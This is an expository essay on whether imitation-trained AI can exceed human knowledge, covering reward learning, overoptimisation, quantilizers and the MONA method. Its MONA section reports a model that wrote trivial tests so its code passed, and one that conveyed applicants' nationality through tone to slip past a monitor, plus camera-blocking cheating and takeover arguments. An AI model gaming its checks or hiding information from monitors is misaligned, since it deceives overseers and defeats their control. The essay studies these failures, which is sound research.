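Imitation can also benefit from differences in what people know. Suppose a cardiologist is right about 90% of heart cases and 50% of skin cases, and a dermatologist is right about 50% of heart cases and 90% of skin cases. If the two kinds of case are equally common, each doctor is right 70% of the time. If each of them wrote 80% of the records in their own specialty, a system that copies the records is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases. It does better than either doctor without any vote, because the records on each subject come mostly from the doctor who knows it better.

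Abreu and colleagues gave a general condition for two experts, a and b, and a model that copies the mixture of their answers. For the model to beat both, the following average over the test cases must be positive:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

For each case, r_a and r_b are the scores the two experts would earn, and g_a and g_b are their shares of the training records on such cases. In the example, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the two doctors had written equal shares of the records on every kind of case, the average would be zero and the copy would be right 70% of the time, the same as each doctor.

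In one simulated world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. This may partly explain why a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky competently. On the internet, though, people who know little about a subject sometimes write a lot about it.

Engineers also combine experts on purpose. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey of learned scheduling and planning methods, describes merging experts with complementary specialties into a "meta-expert". In most of the work it covers, researchers still use a single expert and assume that this expert is reliable and easy to consult.

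Combining facts that no single person knew together is harder for a system. Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as where a person's employer was born. One expert might know who the employer is, and another might know where that employer was born. The model trained on all the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which lay within one expert's knowledge. It then answered questions that required facts from different experts.

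The model was right 34% of the time. Guessing from how often names appear together scored 20%, so the model was combining facts to some extent, but not reliably, even though it knew nearly all the single facts. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could write out its reasoning, and so name the employer before looking for the birthplace, it scored more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues pointed out that writing out the steps turns the problem back into choosing the right expert, because each step is now a fact that somebody knew.

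A model could find a cure this way if one specialist had published half of the necessary knowledge and another had published the rest. The experiment covers only the simplest case, in which the model combines two known facts using a pattern it has seen thousands of times. Abreu and colleagues wrote that their framework does not capture the discovery of new skills.

### Can processing add information?

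Some people argue from information theory that imitation must have a ceiling. Let W stand for the facts about disease, X for the medical records, and Y for anything a machine computes from those records. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So no calculation on the records can yield more information about disease than the records already contain. It seems to follow that a machine trained on human practice cannot know more than people do.

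The theorem is correct, but it leaves out how much computation is needed to extract the information. By its definition, someone who knows the product of two large prime numbers already has all the information about the primes, even if finding them would take longer than a lifetime. Proving a theorem from the axioms of arithmetic likewise adds no information, because the axioms already imply it, but most people would still say that mathematicians make discoveries.

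*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a data set. Of all the models that can run within some time limit, the measure uses the one that allows the shortest total description of the data. That description consists of the model and whatever information is still needed to specify the data once one has the model. The length of the model is the epiplexity, and the observer has to treat the remaining information as random. More computing power can move the boundary between what the observer can learn and what looks random.

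Researchers tested whether computation alone can create something to learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and at each step a fixed rule sets every cell from its own state and its two neighbours' states. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They estimated the epiplexity from how much a model's errors fell during training and how long they kept falling.

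| Rule | How training went | What the rule produced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the result almost perfectly | Very little to learn |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Apparent randomness |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | A large amount of learnable structure |

All three rules are equally short, and each data set took the same number of updates to generate. In the third case, computation turned a simple rule and random starting rows into data that a model could keep learning from.

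A predictor may also need concepts that played no part in producing its data. In Conway's Game of Life, another cellular automaton, the rules refer only to cells and their neighbours. An observer without the computing power to simulate every cell can still make good predictions by recognising gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Finzi and colleagues argue from such cases that a system learning to predict data can learn more than is contained in the process that generated the data. An imitator of doctors might similarly form useful medical concepts that no doctor has, though the Game of Life shows only that this is possible. According to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a good imitator of human decisions might even learn to plan roughly as people do, but without their limit on how far ahead they look.

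Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. The estimates are also rough, since the simpler of the two methods Finzi and colleagues used usually gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous one. But their main point does not depend on exact figures. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, acquired megabytes of knowledge from a few rules, although by the older measures it gained almost no information.

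The theorem still limits what a machine can learn about the world from records alone. Suppose exactly one of two new compounds is poisonous, and nothing in the medical literature indicates which. No amount of computing will let a machine choose the safe one more than half the time, so somebody has to test them. This limit does not apply to a mathematical problem whose answer follows from known axioms. In medicine, it applies only to the parts of a cure that existing evidence leaves open, and nobody knows how large those parts are.

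### Cropley's formula

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has argued that there is a limit to how creative language models can be. The University of South Australia (2025) announced that his study found a built-in mathematical limit of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley said that under current design principles a model could never reach professional or expert standards.

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the calculation. Cropley defined creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. A language model chooses each word according to how probable it is in context. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is probable, but for the same reason it isn't novel. "Red wrench" is novel but makes little sense. Cropley therefore treated novelty as the opposite of effectiveness. If E is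 effectiveness, then

creativity = E × (1 − E)

This is largest, at 0.25, when E is 0.5. Cropley matched that score to the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional creativity.

The algebra is right, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty equals 1 − E. The same assumption would put the same ceiling on people. A novelist whose sentences scored 0.9 for effectiveness would score only 0.1 for novelty, and the product would be 0.09. Cropley avoids this by allowing people, but not language models, to be highly effective and highly novel at once, which is the difference he set out to prove.

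Probability is also a poor guide to what works. A common misconception is a very probable answer to a question, but it is wrong. In the chess experiment, the best move in a difficult position was sometimes one that most weak players missed. The most probable answer is the best one only where most of the people in the record got things right.

The formula also scores novelty one word at a time, while people usually judge a whole work. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word essay in which every word had a 90% chance of coming next. Cropley's formula gives each word a score of only 0.09, but the probability of that exact essay is 0.9^1000, or about 2 in 10^46, so the essay is almost certainly new. It may still be dull, since a new string of words need not express a new idea, but the formula would give the same score to a brilliant essay made of equally predictable words. Similarly, a mathematical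 proof can be original even if each step looks natural.

Studies of text support this criticism. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared readers' judgements of creativity with how unusual each expression's word sequences were. Readers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its sequences were more unusual, but they did not judge the great majority of highly unusual expressions creative, and they judged some with quite ordinary sequences creative. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) rejected improbability as a measure for systems that work through many steps. Such a system may try an approach, lose it from memory and try it again later. The system would then assign the approach a low probability even though it was not new.

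Cropley's view of what current models write has better support than his formula. Dolan reports that Cropley cited studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. Models of the GPT-4 generation beat the average person on it but fell well short of highly creative people. The test is narrow, since words drawn at random from a dictionary would also do well. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, readers still judged human expressions creative more often than those of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two models from 2025. By contrast, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models are already creative if judged by what they produce rather than how they produce it.

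None of these findings supports Cropley's claim that a language model will never produce something truly original and effective. They describe typical outputs of particular models, and average quality is a poor guide to the best result among thousands of attempts. The claim that models cannot reach expert standards also now looks wrong in at least one field, physics, where GPT-6 Astra solved most of Suvrat Raju's specialist-level problems. But like other current models, it was trained by reinforcement as well as imitation.

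## Does learning what people value remove the limit?

A machine that imitates doctors would give the incurable patient palliative care, because that is what the doctors in the record prescribe. A machine that has learned what the doctors are trying to achieve need not stop there. If the goal is the patient's recovery, a treatment that nobody has prescribed may serve it better than any in the record. Similarly, the robot that came closest to copying its user by knocking over the blocks would instead stack them slowly once it had learned that the user wanted them stacked.

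Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that engineers often infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour, partly because the machine must sometimes outperform people. It may also have to work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do.

### From behaviour to a goal, and from the goal to new acts

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how goals lead to choices. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. For two options worth V_A and V_B, this gives

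P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose a machine watches a doctor choose between two drugs. Drug A saves 80% of patients and is expensive, while drug B saves 50% and is cheap. The machine compares two possible goals for the doctor. If the doctor cares about survival, and every ten percentage points are worth one unit, A is worth 3 units more than B and the doctor will choose it 95% of the time. If the doctor cares about money, and the saving is worth 3 units, the doctor will choose A only 5% of the time.

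The doctor chooses A. That choice is about 20 times more likely if the doctor's goal is survival than if it is the other goal, so a machine that started with equal probabilities for the two now assigns survival a probability of about 95%. A second choice of the same kind raises the odds in favor of survival to about 400 to 1.

The machine then searches for whatever scores best on the inferred goal. Suppose its model of physiology predicts that an untried combination of drugs would save 90% of patients. The combination scores one unit higher than A, so the machine recommends it. An imitator would give it almost no probability, because no doctor has prescribed it.

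The 90% figure came from the model of physiology, not from the goal. Value learning gives a machine a goal, but the machine still needs a way to predict what untried treatments do and a way to search through them. If finding a cure takes 2^100 steps of unguided search, learning that people want the cure does not reduce the number of steps.

### Keeping the goal uncertain

In the version that Russell favours, the machine never becomes certain of the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced his assistance game, which then had the same name as the paper. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in the game the person knows that the machine is learning and can teach it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, the game's inventors proved that doing the task as well as possible, as if alone,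 is not the person's best strategy. A surgeon with a trainee may likewise slow down at a difficult point, which would waste time if the surgeon were alone.

Russell lists several results about robots that play this game well. Such a robot leaves people no worse off on average, under certain assumptions about its starting beliefs. It also tends to avoid changing things whose value to people it does not know. Even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will try to increase the number of things they can do.

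Because of this caution, the robot would often have to ask a person before using an invention such as an untried treatment, which is likely to change something whose value the robot has not learned. The person would then have to judge a proposal unlike anything they had seen.

### Learners that beat their teachers

Some machines surpassed their demonstrators in this way long before today's language models. Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Ng and their colleagues used a human pilot's flights to teach a model helicopter aerobatics. The pilot's attempts at a manoeuvre had different flaws, so a computer could combine them to estimate what the pilot intended. The helicopter then flew the manoeuvre better than the pilot had.

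A method called T-REX starts from poor demonstrations that somebody has ranked. It fits a reward function that gives the better demonstrations higher scores, then trains a system to score higher than any of them. This works if whatever separates bad from mediocre performance also separates mediocre from excellent. Otherwise, it can fail badly. For example, if patients did better on 20 milligrams of a drug than on 10, and better on 10 than on none, a reward that rose with the dose would fit the ranking but favour 2,000 milligrams.

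People can also teach a machine something that nobody has demonstrated. In another experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. According to the survey, three processes ran at the same time: the robot practised by reinforcement learning, using the current estimate of the reward; people compared clips of its attempts; and supervised learning adjusted the estimate to fit their choices. The robot learned to do a backflip, although it had never seen one.

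Engineers now train language models in much the same way. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the training that follows pretraining typically includes learning an estimate of users' preferences, either in a separate reward model or implicitly. Engineers usually fit a reward model with the formula for the doctor's choice, using two answers in place of two drugs. They can also take rewards from other sources, such as the number of tests a program passes or a written constitution for the model.

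These methods use less of Russell's idea than the assistance game does, because they don't require the language model to ask people what they want or to remain unsure of it.

### What behaviour leaves open

The machine that watched the doctor reached its conclusion quickly because it considered only two goals and assumed that the doctor was nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They modelled a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and so includes the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward function would fit the behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that produces exactly those actions.

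For a doctor who prescribes palliative care, all of these explanations fit:

- The doctor wants the patient to be comfortable and knows how to achieve it.
- The doctor wants only to do exactly what doctors do, and does it.
- The doctor wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- The doctor wants the patient to suffer, but is so bad at pursuing this aim that every choice has the opposite effect.

If a value-learning machine inferred that the goal is to do exactly what doctors do, it would score each treatment by whether a doctor would have chosen it. It would then be imitating doctors, with no advantage over a machine trained to copy them.

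Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the explanations from habit and from conformity contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also separate the doctor's aims from his or her errors, which makes it longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds hardly any length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a competent doctor who wants to help from a hopeless one who wants to do harm. The argument is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

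A wrong inference could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) to show that, whatever a machine does in this state of ignorance, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could cause.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that designers have to supply normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's goals or biases that observation alone cannot justify. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. This makes the problem less serious in practice than the paper's theorem suggests. For example, a designer can tell the machine that doctors who say they want their patients to live usually mean it.

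Such assumptions are hardest to check for problems nobody has solved. A doctor who wants a cure but doesn't know of one may prescribe palliative care, and so may a doctor who has never thought about a cure. The machine cannot distinguish the two by their prescriptions.

### When a high score stops meaning a good result

A system that optimises a reward model looks for the answers with the highest estimated scores. Some of those answers are very good, but the model badly overrates others.

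Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system optimises harder. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the smaller models' estimates.

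One way they did so was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated score. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the estimated score continued to rise. The true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system and the original one, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the system. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), which curves downward more gradually.

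Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000. The formula still fitted when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall in answer quality. Suppose the estimated score is the true score plus random noise, and both the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. If an answer's estimated score is 2 units above average, its true score will be, on average, 1 unit above average, and noise accounts for the other unit. Optimising harder would then improve the answers by only half as much as the estimated scores rise, but it would never make them worse. Since the answers did get worse, either the noise was of a different kind or the reward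 models made systematic errors on unusual answers.

Training without a separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score, and those verdicts followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

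More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper limit on the improvement that a given number of comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, K is the divergence the designers allow, and σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. If K is not the constraint, the limit is 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ when pM is a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than half.

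They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, though log M fitted almost as well. The reward models had not trained on the test questions, so the growth was this slow even though the models could apply what they had learned to new questions.

The theory assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, and the best guess for an answer nobody has compared is an average score. Real reward models do better because similar answers tend to have similar value, but they would have few similar answers to learn from when judging a radically new cure.

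### Rewards that leave something out

Designers who write a reward function by hand can also fail to foresee a situation. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The engineer tests the reward function on ground without lava, and the function gives lava no penalty. If the robot later meets lava and follows the function exactly as written, it will drive straight into it.

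As a remedy, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed that the robot treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. A function with a huge penalty for lava would have worked equally well on the test ground, so the robot cannot tell whether the designer minds lava. If it is also cautious, it will avoid the lava. The survey, which summarises the paper, reports that the method made undesirable behaviour less likely in experiments.

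The same caution would keep the robot off a good road that the engineer had never seen. The reward function contains no information about the road or the lava, so the robot has to treat them alike until somebody tells it more.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that rewarding results is both useful and dangerous because the designer doesn't have to specify the method. A designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which would be impossible if the designer scored the machine's actions against what people do. But the machine is then free to use any method, including harmful ones.

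They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable machine to a catastrophe, defined as an outcome below a safety threshold that is no higher than the value of the world before the machine was deployed. To write a safe objective, the designer would have to convey an impractical amount of information about human preferences. Under the same conditions, an incompetent machine is safe. For example, a robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and stay down, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score may rearrange the world to do so.

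Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the machine's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. How much this matters for real machines depends on whether the proof's assumptions hold. They assume that the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. They also assume that the machine's objective stays fixed, and Russell's assistance game is meant to avoid a fixed objective.

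### Staying close to what people do

Another approach lets a machine improve on human practice but limits how far the machine can depart from that practice. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in 2015. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each act the probability that a person would do it. It ranks the acts by estimated score and takes acts from the top until their base probabilities add up to some fraction q. It then picks one of these acts at random, with probability proportional to its base probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition.

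The acts that remain have a total base probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1. Each of them therefore gets its base probability divided by q, and every other act gets zero. If P(a) is the base probability of an act and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

With q at 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as people to take any given act. If people would cause a certain disaster once in 10,000 tries, the quantilizer will cause it at most once in 100. This limit holds no matter how wrong the estimated scores are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

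The inequality also limits inventions, and more severely than it limits disasters. If a person would hit on a certain cure once in a billion times, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10 million. That is the best case, and it requires a score that puts the cure in the top 1%. The figure for the disaster is the worst case, because a score that recognised the disaster would exclude it altogether.

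A quantilizer can still do much better than people do on average. If the true values of people's acts follow a bell curve and the scores are accurate, choosing at random from the top 1% of acts gives an average result 2.7 standard deviations above the human average. A hospital that always worked at the level of its best 1% of decisions would save many patients, but probably not a patient whose disease no one knows how to cure.

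The limit also depends on whose actions the base distribution describes. A doctor writing a prescription may have less than one chance in a billion of producing a cure. A large research institute working for ten years has a much better chance. A quantilizer that started from the plans of such institutes could therefore find cures far more often, but it could also cause the kinds of disasters they are prone to cause.

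Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 samples therefore has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q at 1%. With 60,000 samples, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, an answer can become up to 60,000 times more likely, so both rare good answers and rare bad ones can be chosen much more often.

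The protection weakens if a machine quantilizes each step of a long task separately. If q is 1% at each of two steps, a particular pair of acts can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more likely. In the worst case, a disaster with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes certain.

*Embedded Agency* adds several objections. It is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, or how to choose the acceptable risk. Designers will be tempted to keep accepting more risk because performance seems to improve, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that built a successor would also have no particular reason to make that successor one too.

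### Rewarding only steps that people understand

How far an action departs from human practice is at best a rough guide to its danger, since a tiny change to a dose can kill and a completely new kind of bandage may be harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to training that keeps a system close to its starting behaviour. The paper's method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), limits a machine to plans whose merits a human overseer can see.

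They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a strategy its designers would not want and needs at least two steps to do it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it gives an early step credit for the rewards that come later. If r_i is the reward at step i and there are T steps, it trains the system to choose the act at step i that maximises

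r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

(often with less weight on later rewards). MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, A_i, so that the system maximises only

r_i + A_i

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in the long run, made without seeing what the step leads to. A step that sets up a trick the overseer has not thought of earns no extra approval, so training does not encourage it.

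In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better.

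Another experiment used made-up loan applications. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

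The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results, namely the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached from each rewritten application. The model in training again learned to hide the nationality, because doing so led the copy to better-scoring decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that this protection can also keep a system from learning some good strategies. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes they thought could do only limited harm.

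MONA can still improve on imitation. Suppose the approval score for each step is the result an expert could expect to achieve by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained system would then do at least as well as the expert in every situation. At each visit, for example, a medical system would choose the treatment expected to work best if a good doctor handled the rest of the case. The doctor's own choice would be among the options, so the system could not do worse by this measure.

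The overseer's approval can also come from a prediction market or a whole research project, as long as it does not depend on the actual result of the machine's action. Experts can often tell that an experiment is worth running without knowing how it will turn out, so a machine trained with MONA might reach a cure through a series of experiments that experts considered sensible. But it would have trouble learning to prescribe a drug for reasons that no expert could follow, even if the drug worked.

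Nobody yet knows how much performance MONA would lose with realistic overseers. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA with approval from a trained model, using a small simulated world where a system can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results for this world, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5% of trials, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The best system with learned approval never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and too little training probably caused most of its failures.

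### Whether imitation itself is safe

Given these risks, designers might stay with pure imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted everyone's death would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training it to imitate people well makes such behaviour less likely.

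In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger raises the main objection, that an imitator might learn to plan as people do but without their limits. It might then use dangerous means to pursue its goals much further than a person would. Krueger was unsure how serious this was, noting that the imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless and that designers might be able to rule out models that plan.

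Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning and unlimited planning leave very different records. No one has ever planned so thoroughly that they took over the world just to make sure they finished a task. A system intelligent enough to do that should be able to tell the two kinds of planning apart. It would also be odd for training to produce a model that imitates people in most situations but switches to unlimited planning in a few, since that model would be more complicated and fit the data no better.

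They also discuss the worry that a planner inside the imitator might start acting for itself. Suppose the imitator has to predict how a person would get some computers manufactured. It may work out which emails the person would send, but the prediction only produces a list of those emails inside a computer and doesn't send them.

This reply is convincing for a nearly perfect imitator in familiar situations, but less so for one that is only fairly good, which is the kind Krueger had in mind. Small errors can also take an imitator into situations that no person has been in, where nobody can say what a faithful imitation would be. An imitator that runs as thousands of copies at once is in such a situation from the start. The argument also covers only extinction, not lesser harms, and it covers only imitation, while today's language models have also had reinforcement learning.

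Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator of people will not take over the world, because no person has done so. The sceptic uses the same reasoning to argue for a ceiling, saying that a good imitator will not cure a disease that no doctor has cured. Methods that help an imitator surpass its demonstrators, such as always taking its most probable choice, also make it a less exact copy, so they weaken the argument that it is safe.

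### What people are able to judge

Learning a goal removes one limit, because a machine can then look for anything people would recognise as good, instead of only what they already do.

Learning what people value also makes the quality of their judgement more important. A doctor can easily see whether a patient with a previously incurable disease has recovered, but may miss a side effect that takes twenty years to appear. An invention that changed how people live would be harder to judge, since people's values might change as they used it. The AI is therefore limited both by the solutions it can generate and by how well people can judge them.

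## Is invention anything more than recombining what is already known?

A machine that knows people want a cure still has to construct possible cures from the drugs, operations, measurements and theories in the record of human practice. If every invention is a new arrangement of things people already have, that record may contain all the parts of the cure. But some inventions may need a part that nobody has made or imagined yet, and rearranging the record would not be enough to produce them.

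### Inventions made from inventions

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology combines earlier ones. A jet engine contains a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, each with parts of its own, and engineers can use the finished engine as a part of something else. But Arthur also held that every technology uses some natural effect that people have to discover. Laboratories had vacuum tubes and photographic plates well before 1895, but nobody used them to look inside a body until Wilhelm Röntgen noticed invisible rays coming from a tube.

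Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into a model of economic growth. Researchers cross existing ideas in pairs, much as plant breeders cross varieties, and some of the crosses produce a useful new idea that can itself be crossed. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 ideas give

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

If testing a pair takes one day, testing them all takes almost 1,400 years. Combinations of three ideas number more than 166 million.

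Suppose one pair in a thousand is useful. A researcher who tests one random pair a day will find a useful one about every 1,000 days. A colleague who can first discard 99% of the pairs without losing any useful ones will find one about every ten days. Both have the same ideas to combine, so the colleague is a hundred times more productive only because of better choices. Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about whole economies. The number of possible combinations eventually grows so fast that it no longer limits growth, which then depends on how much effort people can spend turning candidates into something that works.

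In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied recombination in United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies involved, and the researchers treated these codes as building blocks. New codes became much rarer over time, but inventors kept producing new combinations of codes at a steady rate. By this measure, most recent novelty comes from combining kinds of technology that already have codes.

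The measure is coarse because each code covers a whole category, so a patent can have only familiar codes and still contain an idea that nobody had before. Patents also leave out scientific theories, which are the most likely place to find ideas that are not combinations.

Whether all invention is recombination also depends on the size of the parts. Every drug is an arrangement of atoms of known elements, and every English sentence is an arrangement of 26 letters. With parts that small, the claim is true of every possible drug or sentence, so it sets no limit on what a machine could invent. It also doesn't help anyone find the right arrangement. With larger parts, such as whole drugs, a hospital could test many of the combinations, but the cure might not be among them. The term "human practice" in the sceptic's argument was ambiguous in the same way.

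### The Wright brothers' aeroplane

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Their letters and notebooks show where much of its design came from.

Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, had published a table of the lift that a curved wing gives at different angles, and the Wright brothers used it to design their early gliders. Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected other people's experiments, had built a glider with two wings braced like a bridge, and the brothers adopted a similar frame. They drove their propellers with chains like those on a bicycle.

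The bicycle may have influenced the Wright brothers' approach to balance. A bicycle is unstable and stays upright because the rider keeps correcting it. Many designers wanted an aircraft that would stay level by itself, but the Wrights wanted one that a pilot would balance continuously. Otto Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. While handling a long cardboard box, Wilbur saw how a braced pair of wings could twist.

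In 1901 their glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. The formula was

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift, S the area of the wings, V the speed of the air and C a number from Lilienthal's table. The constant k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, converts the speed of the air into pressure. Engineers had used a value of 0.005 since the eighteenth century. The Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033, so anyone who used the old value would overestimate the lift by half. Samuel Langley and others had already published lower values, so the literature contained a nearly correct figure alongside the popular wrong one.

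Late in 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, with balances made of hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They used it to compare up to 200 small model wings. Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing he had used, but the Wrights' wings had a different shape. Long, narrow wings performed better in the tests, and the glider the brothers built on these results in 1902 flew well. They had also hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but the shipbuilders had no usable one. So the brothers treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a circle and calculated its thrust from their wind tunnel data.

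Nearly every part of the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a precursor, and even their theory of the propeller combined two familiar ideas. But they had to take measurements to find the right wing, because they could not have found it by rearranging what people had written.

### Would a machine have judged flight impossible?

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, use the Wright brothers to argue that AI systems that learn from past data cannot do what human inventors do. Before 1903, eminent scientists such as Lord Kelvin dismissed heavier-than-air flight, and every serious attempt at powered flight had failed. A system that based its conclusions on the evidence and opinion of the time would have dismissed it too. The Wrights believed it was possible before the data supported that belief. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and used their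 theory of each to decide which experiments to run. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* claims more bluntly that language models can't output text about scientific breakthroughs that have yet to happen.

The evidence in 1900 was more mixed than this suggests. Birds are heavier than air, yet they fly. Lilienthal had made roughly two thousand glides, and George Cayley had separated the problem of lift from that of propulsion about a century earlier. A system that had learned from all of this could have found reasons for optimism as well as Kelvin's doubts.

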